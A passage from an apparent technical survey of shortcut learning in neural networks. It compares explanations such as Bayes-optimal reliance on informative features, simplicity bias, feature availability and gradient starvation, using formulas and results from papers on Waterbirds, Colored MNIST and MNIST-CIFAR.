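$$\mathrm{sign}\left(\frac{u}{\sigma_u^2} + \frac{a}{\sigma_a^2}\right)$$

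The paper's appendix omits the squares from the weights, but this doesn't affect the argument. As the noise in the intended feature shrinks to zero, the feature's weight grows without limit and the shortcut stops mattering. An object's shape is often enough to identify it, and then there is no reason to use the background.

The same conclusion follows from a formula that Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, derive for linear regression. The share of the weight that the best predictor for the training data gives to the intended feature is

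$$\alpha = \frac{\eta_a^2}{\eta_u^2 + \eta_a^2}$$

where $\eta_u$ and $\eta_a$ are the noise levels of the intended feature and the shortcut. For Waterbirds they put these at 0% and 5%, which makes $\alpha$ equal to 1. The best predictor would give the background no weight at all, yet networks with standard training misclassify 40% of new waterbirds on land.

Puli and colleagues call such problems *perception tasks* and give CelebA as another example, since the hair in the picture determines the hair colour. In these tasks the label for a given image is the same in training and testing:

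$$p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) = p_{\text{test}}(y \mid x)$$

The shift changes how often each kind of image appears but not the correct answer for any of them. A predictor that is optimal on every kind of image in training therefore remains optimal after the shift, so the shift alone cannot explain the errors.

This objection applies to most of the standard benchmarks. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) calls a fully informative core feature with an imperfect shortcut one of the most canonical cases. Nagarajan et al. and Puli et al. attribute the failure in such cases partly to how training selects among solutions that all fit the data, and *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) repeats that explanation.

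The training results are also a problem for this view. The optimal predictor in the Bayes example would misclassify every conflicting training sample, but Sagawa and colleagues' large networks correctly classified nearly all of the conflicting samples in their training data.

### When a perfect feature is noisy in practice

A defender of the view can reply that a feature that predicts the label perfectly in principle may still be noisy when a finite network extracts it. A bird's shape determines its kind, but a network trained on a few thousand photographs makes errors in detecting shape, and the background can correct some of them. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) make this argument for text in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. In their linear model, a shortcut gets no weight when the intended feature is measured exactly, and more weight as the measurement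 becomes noisier. They argue that imperfect learned features have much the same effect as noisy measurements.

Nam and colleagues' results give this reply some support. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, their network averages about 95% accuracy on new images with the same mixture as its 95% aligned training data, compared with 80% when the data have no correlation. The type of image damage therefore predicts the label better than what this network learns about the object, and the two reliabilities happen to match those in the Bayes example. On Colored MNIST, the gain is only about two points.

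How useful a feature is also depends on the network. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) formalizes this with *usable information*, the information a given type of model can extract, and shows that a shortcut can have more of it than the core feature. In one example, a white patch appears in the bottom left corner of even digits and the bottom right corner of odd ones. A fully connected network can learn to use the patch's position, but a Deep Sets network cannot, because its output does not depend on where the patch is.

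Kaushik and colleagues tested their account by replacing words in film reviews with random ones. Replacing the words that people had identified as expressing the sentiment lowered a linear classifier's accuracy by about 11% on film reviews and 29% on Yelp reviews. Replacing other words lowered accuracy by about 10% on film reviews but raised it by 1.5% on Yelp. This fits the idea that adding noise to one feature makes a model rely more on the other. The results were less clear when they fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Noise in the less relevant words lowered accuracy on other datasets by 2.3% to 5.5%, although their account would suggest an improvement.

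Imperfect extraction cannot be the whole explanation either. Puli and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,000 samples in which one of the 300 inputs was the label itself, so there was nothing to extract. Another input was a shortcut that matched the label 90% of the time and had ten times the scale of the label input. The model fitted all the training data, but its accuracy was below 40% on data where the shortcut matched the label 10% of the time.

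Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, compared models with the optimal classifier in a task where some use of the shortcut is justified. The intended feature was right 90% of the time, the shortcut was no more reliable, and the two were correlated. They measured each model's excess reliance on the shortcut by subtracting the optimal classifier's reliance from the model's. Linear models came close to the optimum, but networks with even one nonlinear hidden layer relied on the shortcut too much. The excess grew when the shortcut had a larger scale in the input, even though scale did not affect how well the shortcut predicted the label.

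Noisy labels can also make a model rely more on the shortcut without making the shortcut more informative. In the simulations in *Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024), the intended feature determines the original label, and some labels are then flipped at random. The shortcut contains no information about which labels flipped, so the optimal predictor still ignores it. Yet the flips increased the error on conflicting samples much more than on aligned ones. The Bayes argument fits Arjovsky and colleagues' digits but not these simulations, because the colour of the digits depends on the label after flipping and so adds information.

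### Where the view applies

The view is strongest when the input does not determine the label. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of predicting a biopsy result from an X-ray of the same patient. The image may leave doubt about the tumour, and anything else in it that correlates with the result, such as a mark left by a particular hospital's scanner, can reduce that doubt. They expect standard training to have fewer problems when people label the same images the model receives, because the image then nearly determines the label. Badly blurred or partly hidden objects are an exception, because the image may not show enough of the intended feature even if the labeller knew the answer.

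In cases like the X-ray, avoiding the shortcut makes the model less accurate on familiar data, and whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how likely the correlation is to change. A hospital that will only ever use its own scanner may be better off with the shortcut. For naming birds or hair colours, a model that used only the intended feature could in principle be just as accurate on familiar data, so a complete explanation has to include why standard training doesn't produce such a model.

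## The view that models learn the easier feature first

Standard training may favour a shortcut, even when the intended feature fully determines the label, because the shortcut is easier to learn. If so, a correlation should do harm only when the shortcut is easier to learn than the intended feature. Nam and colleagues tested this by swapping which feature was the intended one and which was the shortcut.

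They used training data in which 99% of the samples were bias-aligned. They trained one network to name the digit, with colour as the shortcut, and another to name the colour, with the digit as the shortcut. They did the same with objects and types of image damage, and compared each network with one trained on data without the correlation.

| Dataset | Label | Shortcut | Balanced accuracy, 99% aligned | Balanced accuracy, unbiased training |
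|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Digit | Colour | 50.3% | 96.4% |
| Colored MNIST | Colour | Digit | 99.97% | 100% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, first version | Object | Damage | 22.7% | 80.0% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, first version | Damage | Object | 98.3% | 99.6% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, second version | Object | Damage | 21.1% | 79.7% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, second version | Damage | Object | 98.6% | 99.8% |

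Each digit goes with one colour, so digit and colour predict each other equally well. The strength of the correlation therefore can't explain why accuracy falls by 46 points when the network names digits but by only 0.03 points when it names colours. Nam and colleagues call a bias *malignant* if training on the biased data gives lower accuracy on a balanced test set than training on unbiased data, and *benign* if it does not. Colour is a malignant bias for a network that names digits, while the digit is a benign bias for a network that names colours. They conclude that a bias is malignant when its feature is easier to learn than the intended one.

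### How the losses change during training

Nam and colleagues also plotted the training loss separately for aligned and conflicting samples. With a malignant bias, the loss on aligned samples falls quickly to near zero. The loss on conflicting samples rises at first and starts to fall only once the aligned loss is close to zero.

The rise makes sense if the network learns the colour rule first. An untrained network that gives all ten digits the same probability has a loss of $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, on every image. Once it has learned that red means 1, it may give a red 7 only a 1% chance of being a 7, which raises the loss on that image to about 4.6. The later fall means the network eventually fits the conflicting training images, but it may still misclassify new ones, as happened on Waterbirds.

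With a benign bias, the loss curves for aligned and conflicting samples almost coincide, although conflicting samples are just as rare. Rarity alone therefore does not make a network fit conflicting samples later. If the network learns the intended feature first, it can classify both kinds of sample correctly, so both losses fall together.

The order is not always this clear. In *Complexity Matters*, some of the artificial features are "staircase" functions, whose value depends on a sum of terms. The first term is a single input, the second is the product of two inputs, the third is the product of three, and so on. Networks learn these terms one after another. They learn parts of the shortcut and parts of the intended feature over the same period, so at no stage have they learned only the shortcut.

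The swap experiment also leaves room for the argument that the shortcut is useful information. Without the correlation, the network recognises digits with 96.4% accuracy, whereas colour matches the digit in 99% of the biased training data. If errors fall evenly on the nine wrong digits, Bayes' rule gives these odds in favour of the colour's digit when shape and colour disagree:

$$\frac{0.99/0.01}{0.964/0.036} \approx 3.7$$

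A learner that recognised shapes this imperfectly would be right to follow colour. In the reversed task, the network recognises colours perfectly, so it doesn't need the digit. This argument doesn't explain every result. At an aligned share of 95%, the same odds favour shape by about 1.4 to 1, yet accuracy on conflicting digits had already dropped to 75%. Even so, a clean test of the view needs a harder feature that, once learned, is at least as reliable as the easy one.

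### Counting the pieces in a decision boundary

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues built such a test in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). They measured how simple a feature is by the smallest number of linear pieces that a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone, so their definition of "easy" does not depend on what a network ends up learning.

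The simplest feature is a number between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other, so a single threshold separates the classes. The more complex features are *slabs*, in which the classes alternate along a line. A 5-slab feature has five such regions, so separating the classes takes four thresholds. A 7-slab feature takes six.

One of their datasets has 50 features, of which one is linear and 49 are 5-slabs. Each feature alone is enough to classify every sample. They rotated the data randomly so that no single input coordinate would correspond to a feature.

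To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled one set of features at a time. Shuffling gives each sample a value drawn from the whole dataset, which breaks the feature's link with the label but keeps its overall distribution. If a network depends entirely on the linear feature, shuffling that feature should reduce its accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the others should leave its accuracy unchanged.

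Shah and colleagues found that fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks relied only on the simplest feature. Shuffling all 49 slab features did not even change the networks' confidence. The result was the same when the simplest feature was a 5-slab and the rest were 7-slabs, so the preferred feature need not be linear. A wide network still used only the linear feature alongside 249 slab features. Yet when Shah and colleagues removed the linear feature, networks learned the slabs from the same number of samples and reached 100% accuracy.

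They then made the simple feature less reliable than the complex ones. In 10% of the samples, they drew the linear feature at random from a narrow band around zero, where it gives no information about the class. This limited the accuracy possible from the linear feature to 95%, while each of the 7-slab features still allowed 100%. They trained six sizes of fully connected network and searched over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay. Test accuracy was between 94.0% and 94.9%, and fell to 50% when they shuffled the linear feature, which shows that the networks relied on it even though it was less reliable.

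This result is hard to reconcile with the view that networks use a shortcut because it is informative. An optimal learner would use the slabs, and the networks could learn them when no other predictive feature was available. Training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so the networks also fitted most of the training samples that the linear feature misclassifies. They did this without learning the slabs, which would have let them classify new samples of that kind.

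Shah and colleagues repeated the test with images. Each image in their MNIST-CIFAR dataset joins a handwritten digit to a photograph, with zeros paired with cars in one class and ones paired with trucks in the other. Four standard image networks classified these images perfectly using only the digit, and shuffling the photographs had no effect on their outputs. One of these networks reached 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone. Because this is slightly below the accuracy possible with the digits, the slab data are clearer evidence that simplicity outweighs reliability.

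They also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer, trained on one linear feature, one 3-slab feature and many pure-noise inputs. After a fixed number of training steps, the weights on the linear feature are roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as those on the slab feature, where $d$ is the number of inputs. The proof covers only a short training run, and it uses the hinge loss, under which a sample stops affecting the weight updates once its margin is large enough. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves for log-loss that a network learns a linear shortcut before an intended feature that depends on whether two inputs match.

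### The same feature as shortcut and as intended feature

The MNIST-CIFAR result has held up with newer methods. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained a four-layer network on the joined images, then swapped one half of each test image for a half from the other class. Swapping the digits caused errors on nearly 100% of images, while swapping the photographs had no effect. Muon, a recent optimiser that gives more weight to less prominent features, did not help. Yunis then retrained the network repeatedly, each time blocking the three strongest directions in every weight matrix from earlier rounds. In later rounds the network relied on the photographs, and swapping them caused errors on more than 70% of images. The network could therefore use the photographs but did not while the digits were available.

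Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, repeated the role swap with joined images. In one dataset, the label is one of four photograph classes, and each digit appears with only two of them (the digit 1, for example, with cars and cats). Du tested the network on all combinations.

| Label | Shortcut | Accuracy on all combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Digit | 49.4% |
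| Digit | Photograph | 99.2% |
| Digit | Position of a white corner | 50.0% |
| Position of a white corner | Digit | 100% |

Whether a feature is a harmful shortcut depends on the feature the task requires the model to learn. The digit is harmful when the task is to name photographs, but harmless when the task is to name the position of a white corner. When the task is to name the digit, the white corner is a harmful shortcut and the photograph is harmless.

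Du's networks used the harder feature when the easy one did not determine the class. When the image contained a 1, the network predicted "car" or "cat" 99.7% of the time, and it classified 99% of the dogs as cats. It used the digit to narrow the options to two and the photograph to choose between them. Shah and colleagues' networks did not need this second step, because the digit already determined the class.

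### Predictive power and availability

In everyday use, "easy" can mean that a feature predicts the label well or that a network can extract it without much trouble. Hermann and colleagues separate the two. *Predictivity* is how reliably a feature indicates the label. *Availability* covers everything else that makes a network more likely to use it. They generate two numbers for each sample, a shortcut $z_s$ and an intended feature $z_c$, and combine them into an input with 100 dimensions:

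$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c$$

Here $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions, and $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ set the scale of each feature, which is one form of availability.

With a large enough difference in scale, networks relied more on the shortcut than on the intended feature, even when the shortcut was less predictive. Deeper networks relied on the shortcut more than shallow ones did.

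An approximate calculation for very wide two-layer networks with ReLU units, the most common kind of nonlinear unit, gives a simple condition. The network is more sensitive to the shortcut when

$$\alpha_s \mu_s > \alpha_c \mu_c$$

where $\mu$ measures predictivity, as the distance from a class's average to the midpoint between the classes, in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90% of the time has $\mu = 1.28$, and one that is right 85% of the time has $\mu = 1.04$. The shortcut then needs only about 24% more scale to have the greater influence. However, the two sensitivities differ only from the ninth derivative onwards, so the calculation gives the direction of the effect and says little about its size.

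The same calculation shows no such effect in linear networks. This matches Hermann and colleagues' experiments, but Puli and colleagues' linear model did rely on a larger-scale shortcut, so availability can matter even without a nonlinear network. That model had about three samples per input, compared with 32 here, which gave it more capacity to fit individual samples.

In images, size is one source of availability. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square in each picture and used the colour of each shape to indicate the class. A ResNet-18 relied on the larger shape, even when the smaller one was more predictive. Backgrounds usually take up more of a photograph than the object does, which may partly explain why they are such effective shortcuts.

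They then changed the availability of the background in Waterbirds. When the kind of bird was 99% predictive, making the background more predictive lowered accuracy on conflicting images much more than it would for an optimal classifier. Making the birds larger, removing patches of the background and removing its colour each raised accuracy on those images. Because these changes don't alter the correlation in the training data, they are better evidence for the role of ease than a comparison between two datasets, although a background without colour may also be harder to identify as water or land.

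Other measures separate availability from the correlation less clearly. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) uses the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one sample changes the network's output on another. For very wide networks trained with squared error, the error in the direction of the kernel's $i$-th eigenvector shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $t$ the training time and $\lambda_i$ the eigenvalue. These networks therefore learn directions with large eigenvalues first. Lim and colleagues call a feature available if it lines up with these directions. They report that shortcuts in realistic image data predict the label less well than the intended features but are more available.

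Their analysis of linear networks also complicates this view. If the data form clusters whose centres $\mu_k$ are at right angles to each other, each cluster's eigenvalue is a constant plus $\pi_k\|\mu_k\|^2$, where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data. If aligned samples form the large clusters, raising the aligned share therefore makes the shortcut more available.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) contains a similar mixture. In its linear model the intended feature has strength $\beta_c$, the shortcut has strength $\beta_s$, and the shortcut dominates when

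$$\beta_s(2q-1) > \beta_c$$

with $q$ the aligned share. The shortcut must be 11% stronger than the intended feature when $q$ is 95%, but only 1% stronger when it is 99.5%. The paper acknowledges that this condition conflates a feature's strength with the imbalance in the data.

### How much data it takes to switch features

If ease and predictive power pull in opposite directions, the amount of training data may decide between them. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as if it looked for the shortest description of its training labels. The description has two parts, the bits needed to specify the model and the bits needed to correct its predictions. On average, the part of the length that depends on the choice of model $p$ is

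$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the length of the model, $N$ is the number of training samples and $D(p)$ is the number of extra bits per label that its imperfect predictions cost. A model that uses the shortcut has a small $L$ and a larger $D$. Setting the totals for the two models equal gives the dataset size at which the intended feature becomes the cheaper choice:

$$N^* = \frac{L_{\text{intended}} - L_{\text{shortcut}}}{D_{\text{shortcut}} - D_{\text{intended}}}$$

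If the intended feature takes 1,000 more bits to specify and saves 0.1 bits per sample, the switch comes at 10,000 samples.

This formula accounts for several earlier results. When the shortcut is perfectly correlated with the label, as in MNIST-CIFAR, the intended feature saves no bits per sample, so the model never switches to it, however much data it has. In a two-class task where the intended feature determines the label, the feature saves about 0.29 bits per sample when 95% of samples are aligned and 0.05 bits when 99.5% are, so the switch needs about six times as much data at 99.5%. In a dataset of fixed size, accuracy on conflicting samples should therefore fall as the aligned share rises, as it did on Colored MNIST.

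The formula may even be consistent with the results of Shah and colleagues, whose networks relied on a 95% accurate linear feature instead of perfectly accurate ones. The linear feature was uninformative for 10% of samples, so using it requires an average of 0.1 bits per sample. If learning the slabs alone takes $N_0$ samples, and at most about one bit for each, then the switch could come as late as $10N_0$ samples. A training set large enough for a network to learn the slabs on their own could still be too small to make it abandon the linear feature.

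Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured digits with a small watermark at the edge of the image. The task was to tell small digits from large ones. To estimate the length of each model, they trained separate networks on data in which only one feature was correlated with the label, and added up each network's excess loss until it had learned that feature. They then predicted the dataset size at which networks would switch features. Across their settings, the predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts that they drop one feature completely when they start using the other.

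In one setting, the watermark predicted the label better than the digit did, but it was harder to learn because a network had to learn many separate patterns to use it. Networks relied on the digit when they had a moderate amount of data and switched to the watermark when they had more. This is an exception to the claim that only easier shortcuts are harmful. A shortcut that is harder to learn than the intended feature can also do harm if it adds information by predicting the label better and there is enough data to learn it.

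In some of the experiments in *Complexity Matters*, networks trained on fresh samples at every step, so the data never ran out. The features are parity functions, which multiply several +1 or −1 inputs together, and features with more inputs are harder to learn. Even when 99% of samples were aligned, networks eventually learned the intended feature perfectly. Simpler shortcuts delayed this more, but shortcuts almost as complex as the intended feature also caused a substantial delay. When the dataset was limited, slower learning was accompanied by lower final accuracy. The harm therefore depends on how much easier the shortcut is to learn than the intended feature, and even a small difference can cause some.

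### Measuring ease without looking at the outcome

The view that models learn the easier feature first may be circular. If the only evidence that colour is easier than shape is that networks learn colour, then ease can't explain why they learn it. Nam and colleagues' experiment is open to this objection, because they define a malignant bias by the damage it does and then infer that its feature is easier.

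*Beyond Distribution Shift* comes close to the same problem in its formal definition, which counts a shortcut as harmful when removing the correlation makes the label harder for the model to predict. But it also reports an experiment that could have contradicted the view. The experiment measures difficulty by *prediction depth*, the number of layers an image must pass through before a simple classifier's guesses from the network's internal representations stop changing. The difficulty score for each type of image is its average depth. The experiment then stacks two types of image in one picture, with a perfect correlation between them, trains a ResNet-18 and blanks out the shortcut at test time.

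| Intended feature (difficulty) | Shortcut (difficulty) | Accuracy without the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (3.9) | Photographs (6.8) | 99.0% |
| Clothing (3.9) | Digits (2.2) | 50.8% |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | Photographs (6.8) | 98.3% |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | Digits (2.2) | 50.5% |
| Digits (2.2) | Photographs (6.8) | 99.5% |
| Digits (2.2) | Characters with a white patch (1.1) | 68.8% |

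A blank half gives no information about the class, so a model that uses only the shortcut would score about 50%. The difficulty scores correctly predict which shortcuts do harm in all six cases. The last result, from the pair with the smallest difference in difficulty, varied by about 20 points between runs, which again suggests that the effect is a matter of degree.

Other researchers have also measured how hard each feature is to learn on its own. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) measures the size of the network needed to fit one feature of simple drawn shapes. Colour needs about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600, shape 17,600 and orientation more than 273,000. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), networks that could use any of the four features favoured them in that order, whatever their architecture or training algorithm. *Feature selection of neural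 networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) counts training epochs instead. Its networks favoured the low-level feature over more abstract symbols, which took far longer to learn on their own.

The measures differ in what a researcher has to know or do before using them.

| Measure of ease | What it requires | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pieces in the decision boundary | Knowing how the data were made | Shah and colleagues |
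| Number of inputs in a parity function | Knowing how the data were made | *Complexity Matters* |
| Scale or size in the input | Knowing or measuring the inputs | Hermann and colleagues |
| Alignment with the kernel's leading directions | A network and the biased training data | Lim and colleagues |
| Parameters needed | Training on each feature alone | *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* |
| Epochs needed | Training on each feature alone | *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* |
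| Prediction depth | Training on each type of image alone | *Beyond Distribution Shift* |
| Description length | Training on each feature alone | Marty and colleagues |
| Loss of balanced accuracy | The biased training run itself | Nam and colleagues |

Only the first three measures can be determined before training, and they apply mainly to artificial data. Nobody knows, for example, how many linear pieces it takes to separate waterbirds from landbirds. Training on each feature alone is a reasonable substitute, because the result doesn't depend on which feature the model relies on when both are present. But it defines simplicity by how easily a network learns. Marty and colleagues acknowledge this about their own measure, on which a simple model is one that a network learns from few samples. The view then becomes that the feature a network learns faster alone is also the one it relies on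 when it has both, and experiments can still contradict this.

Any such measure also applies only to a particular network, as the Deep Sets example showed, and earlier training can change the ranking of features. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) builds on a finding that one can predict a feature's influence on a fine-tuned language model from how easily the feature can be extracted after pretraining and how much evidence for it the fine-tuning data contain. A researcher could therefore measure extractability before fine-tuning a pretrained model, but would have to measure it again for a model with different pretraining.

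## The view that aligned samples dominate the gradient and hold back the intended feature

Learning the shortcut first does harm mainly because many networks then fail to learn the intended feature, even after hundreds of epochs. One explanation involves the gradient, the sum of contributions from all training samples that determines how each step changes the weights. Aligned samples dominate this sum at the start because there are so many of them. Once the model classifies them confidently, they contribute almost nothing, and little gradient is left to make the model learn anything else.

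For two classes and log-loss, the strength of a sample's push is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

where $m$ is its margin. This is 0.5 at a margin of 0, about 0.05 at 3 and about 0.95 at −3. A confidently correct sample therefore pushes about a tenth as hard as it did at the start of training, and a confidently misclassified one nearly twice as hard.

### Four points and a slow correction

Nagarajan and colleagues study the effect of sheer numbers, which they call *statistical skew*, in a very simple dataset. Each sample has an intended feature $u$ equal to its label, $+1$ or $-1$, and a shortcut $a$ that matches the label with probability $q$, the aligned share. There are only four distinct points, two aligned and two conflicting. (The dataset excludes a second mechanism, *geometric skew*, which depends on how hard the samples are to fit.)

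The *max-margin classifier* for these points ignores the shortcut for any $q$ below 1. It is the linear classifier with the smallest weights that still gives every training sample a margin of at least 1. A weight on the shortcut would lower the margin of some points, and the weight on the intended feature would have to grow to compensate. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent with log-loss approaches the max-margin classifier if it runs forever on data that a linear classifier can separate, so the correlation should not matter in the long run.

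It does matter at the first step. With both weights at zero, all samples push equally hard, so the update is the average of each label times its input. This average is 1 for the intended feature and

$$q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$$

for the shortcut. At an aligned share of 95% the shortcut gets a push of 0.9, almost as large as that of the intended feature.

Nagarajan and colleagues work out exactly what happens next under the exponential loss $e^{-m}$, which behaves like log-loss when margins are large. After training time $t$, the weights are

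$$w_u = \tfrac12\big[\ln(1+2qt) + \ln(1+2(1-q)t)\big]$$

$$w_a = \tfrac12\big[\ln(1+2qt) - \ln(1+2(1-q)t)\big]$$

The shortcut weight $w_a$ rises towards a ceiling of $\tfrac12\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, which is 1.47 at 95%. At the ceiling the few conflicting samples push it down exactly as hard as the many aligned samples push it up. The intended weight $w_u$ has no ceiling, because both kinds of sample push it up, but the pushes weaken as margins grow and the weight increases only like $\ln t$. At an aligned share of 95%, the formulas give these values:

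| Training time | Intended weight | Shortcut weight | Shortcut relative to intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 84% |
| 10 | 1.84 | 1.15 | 62% |
| 100 | 3.83 | 1.43 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 6.08 | 1.47 | 24% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.98 | 1.47 | 11% |

Training a thousand times longer only about halves the shortcut's relative weight. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that this relative weight also shrinks like $1/\ln t$ with training time $t$ when the intended feature has many dimensions, and that it shrinks more slowly when a larger share of the samples is aligned. Their proof assumes a linear classifier that starts from zero weights and takes infinitely small steps. It also assumes that the intended feature determines the label and has the same distribution among aligned and conflicting training samples.

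The result is weaker than it may look, because this model never misclassifies a conflicting point whose features are as strong as in training. The conflicting margin is $w_u - w_a = \ln(1+2(1-q)t)$, which is positive from the start. The model makes errors only if the intended feature is weaker in a test sample than in the training samples, or the shortcut is stronger. At $t = 100$, for example, it misclassifies a conflicting sample whose intended feature has a third of the usual strength.

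A larger shortcut does cause errors early on. If the shortcut has size $B$, the first updates push the conflicting margin below zero whenever

$$B^2(2q-1) > 1$$

When 95% of samples are aligned, a shortcut 6% larger than the intended feature is enough to cause errors on conflicting samples, but the errors don't last. The shortcut's contribution to the output never exceeds 1.47, however large $B$ is, and the intended weight passes this value after about eight units of time. Statistical skew alone therefore explains why some reliance on the shortcut remains, but not why a trained network would get most conflicting samples wrong.

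### Copying the aligned samples

In most experiments, a higher aligned share also means fewer conflicting samples to learn from. Nagarajan and colleagues raised the aligned share by copying aligned images, which left the number of conflicting samples unchanged. They started with 30,000 images of handwritten digits, with the task of telling 0–4 from 5–9, and made two versions of each image. An extra image channel served as the shortcut, aligned with the label in one version and conflicting in the other. Across the resulting 60,000 images, the shortcut and the label were uncorrelated. They then repeated the aligned images until there were 10 for every conflicting one, which gave 330,000 images.

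The larger set contains the same distinct images as the smaller one, including all 30,000 conflicting ones. The sets differ only in how much weight the aligned images have in the average loss. Even so, a fully connected network trained on the larger set relied more on the shortcut, losing more accuracy when the shortcut's size changed or its correlation was reversed.

They found the same with a convolutional network that sorted small photographs into ten classes, where the shortcut was a coloured line. They used only 5,000 distinct photographs and copied aligned images until these outnumbered the conflicting ones about nine to one. The network trained without a correlation was not completely robust here either, and they suspect further causes specific to neural networks. The experiments show that the aligned share has an effect separate from the number of conflicting samples, but not that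 it accounts for most of the failure.

### How fitted samples stop contributing

The second half of the process is called *gradient starvation*. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In one of the paper's examples, a network separated cats from dogs by how light the picture was. It did not learn the whiskers and outlines that were also in the pictures, because they were much less frequent cues than the light.

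The size of the effect follows from the strength of each sample's push. Suppose a network has learned the shortcut as well as possible and nothing about the intended feature. With log-loss and an aligned share of 95%, its margin is then about 2.9 on aligned samples and −2.9 on conflicting ones. Each aligned sample pushes with strength 0.05 and each conflicting sample with strength 0.95, so the total push from each kind is

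$$0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.0475$$

The two totals cancel for the shortcut, so it stops growing. For the intended feature they add, giving a total push of 0.095. Without the correlation, a network at the same stage would have margins of zero and a total push of 0.5, so the correlation reduces the push to learn the intended feature to 19% of that value. In general, the remaining fraction is $4q(1-q)$, a result *Complexity Matters* gives for networks that split into a part for the shortcut and a part for the intended feature.

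| Aligned share | Pressure on the intended feature, relative to no correlation |
|---|---|
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 7.8% |
| 99% | 4.0% |
| 99.5% | 2.0% |

Nearly all the lost pressure to learn the intended feature comes from the aligned samples. In Waterbirds, a network could learn the shapes of birds from the 4,555 aligned photographs. But once it can classify them by background, they contribute little to learning those shapes, and much of the remaining pressure has to come from the 240 conflicting photographs.

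Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned this into a formal definition. They describe each feature by its strength $s$ in the training data and by $z^*$, the network's response to it at the end of training. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

$$\frac{\mathrm{d}z_2^*}{\mathrm{d}(s_1^2)} < 0$$

Making feature 1 stronger leaves the trained network less responsive to feature 2, even though feature 2 has not changed. They prove that this happens when feature 1 is the stronger feature and the two are coupled, meaning they occur in the same samples. If each feature occurred in separate samples, fitting one would not weaken the gradient for learning the other.

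The proof covers a two-class task with two weakly coupled features. It assumes a penalty on large weights and a network so wide that its output is effectively a linear function of its weights. The result is stronger than the slowdown just calculated because it concerns the end of training, but it holds only under these conditions.

Their simplest experiment has no shortcut in the usual sense. They trained a network with 500 hidden units on two classes of points that formed interlocking crescents in the plane, and it learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then moved the points slightly, so that a straight line could separate the classes with a narrow gap of 0.1. The network now relied on the horizontal coordinate alone, and its boundary ran very close to some of the points. Longer training, several standard ways of limiting overfitting and a different optimiser all failed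 to restore the curved boundary.

They also reproduced two known failures of standard training. Accuracy was 23.7% on Arjovsky and colleagues' coloured digits after the correlation reversed, and 40.4% on blond men in CelebA. These results don't show what caused the failures.

Starvation can protect a network from overfitting if the strongest feature also holds in the test data, because the network ignores weaker ones. Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the harmful case with a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network that learns to follow the arrows makes no errors on the book, so training doesn't push it to learn chess, even though the games contain all it would need.

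### Why the shortcut needs a head start

Frequency alone would favour the intended feature, which matches the label in every sample, over the shortcut, which matches it in only 95%. If the network learns the intended feature faster, starvation holds back the shortcut instead. The network then classifies both aligned and conflicting samples correctly, so little gradient remains for learning the shortcut. This would explain why Nam and colleagues' networks classified colours almost perfectly even when the digit matched the colour in 99% of the images.

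Starvation therefore complements the view that models learn the easier feature first, because it explains why that feature stays ahead. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* combines the two ideas less explicitly. Its theorem compares only how fast the shortcut and the intended feature start to grow, but the paper concludes that the shortcut's effect will be evident throughout training. The example of four points shows that a faster start doesn't guarantee this, so the conclusion needs a further argument about what happens after the network has learned the shortcut.

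### A linear shortcut against XOR

LaBonte and Muthukumar provide such an argument for a small network, following it from its random starting weights to its accuracy on each kind of sample. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, all $+1$ or $-1$. The label depends on the first two:

$$y = -x_1 x_2$$

The label is $+1$ if the first two numbers differ and $-1$ if they match, a rule known as *exclusive or* (XOR). Neither number is correlated with the label on its own, so a network has to combine them. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label with probability $q$, and the remaining $d-3$ are random noise.

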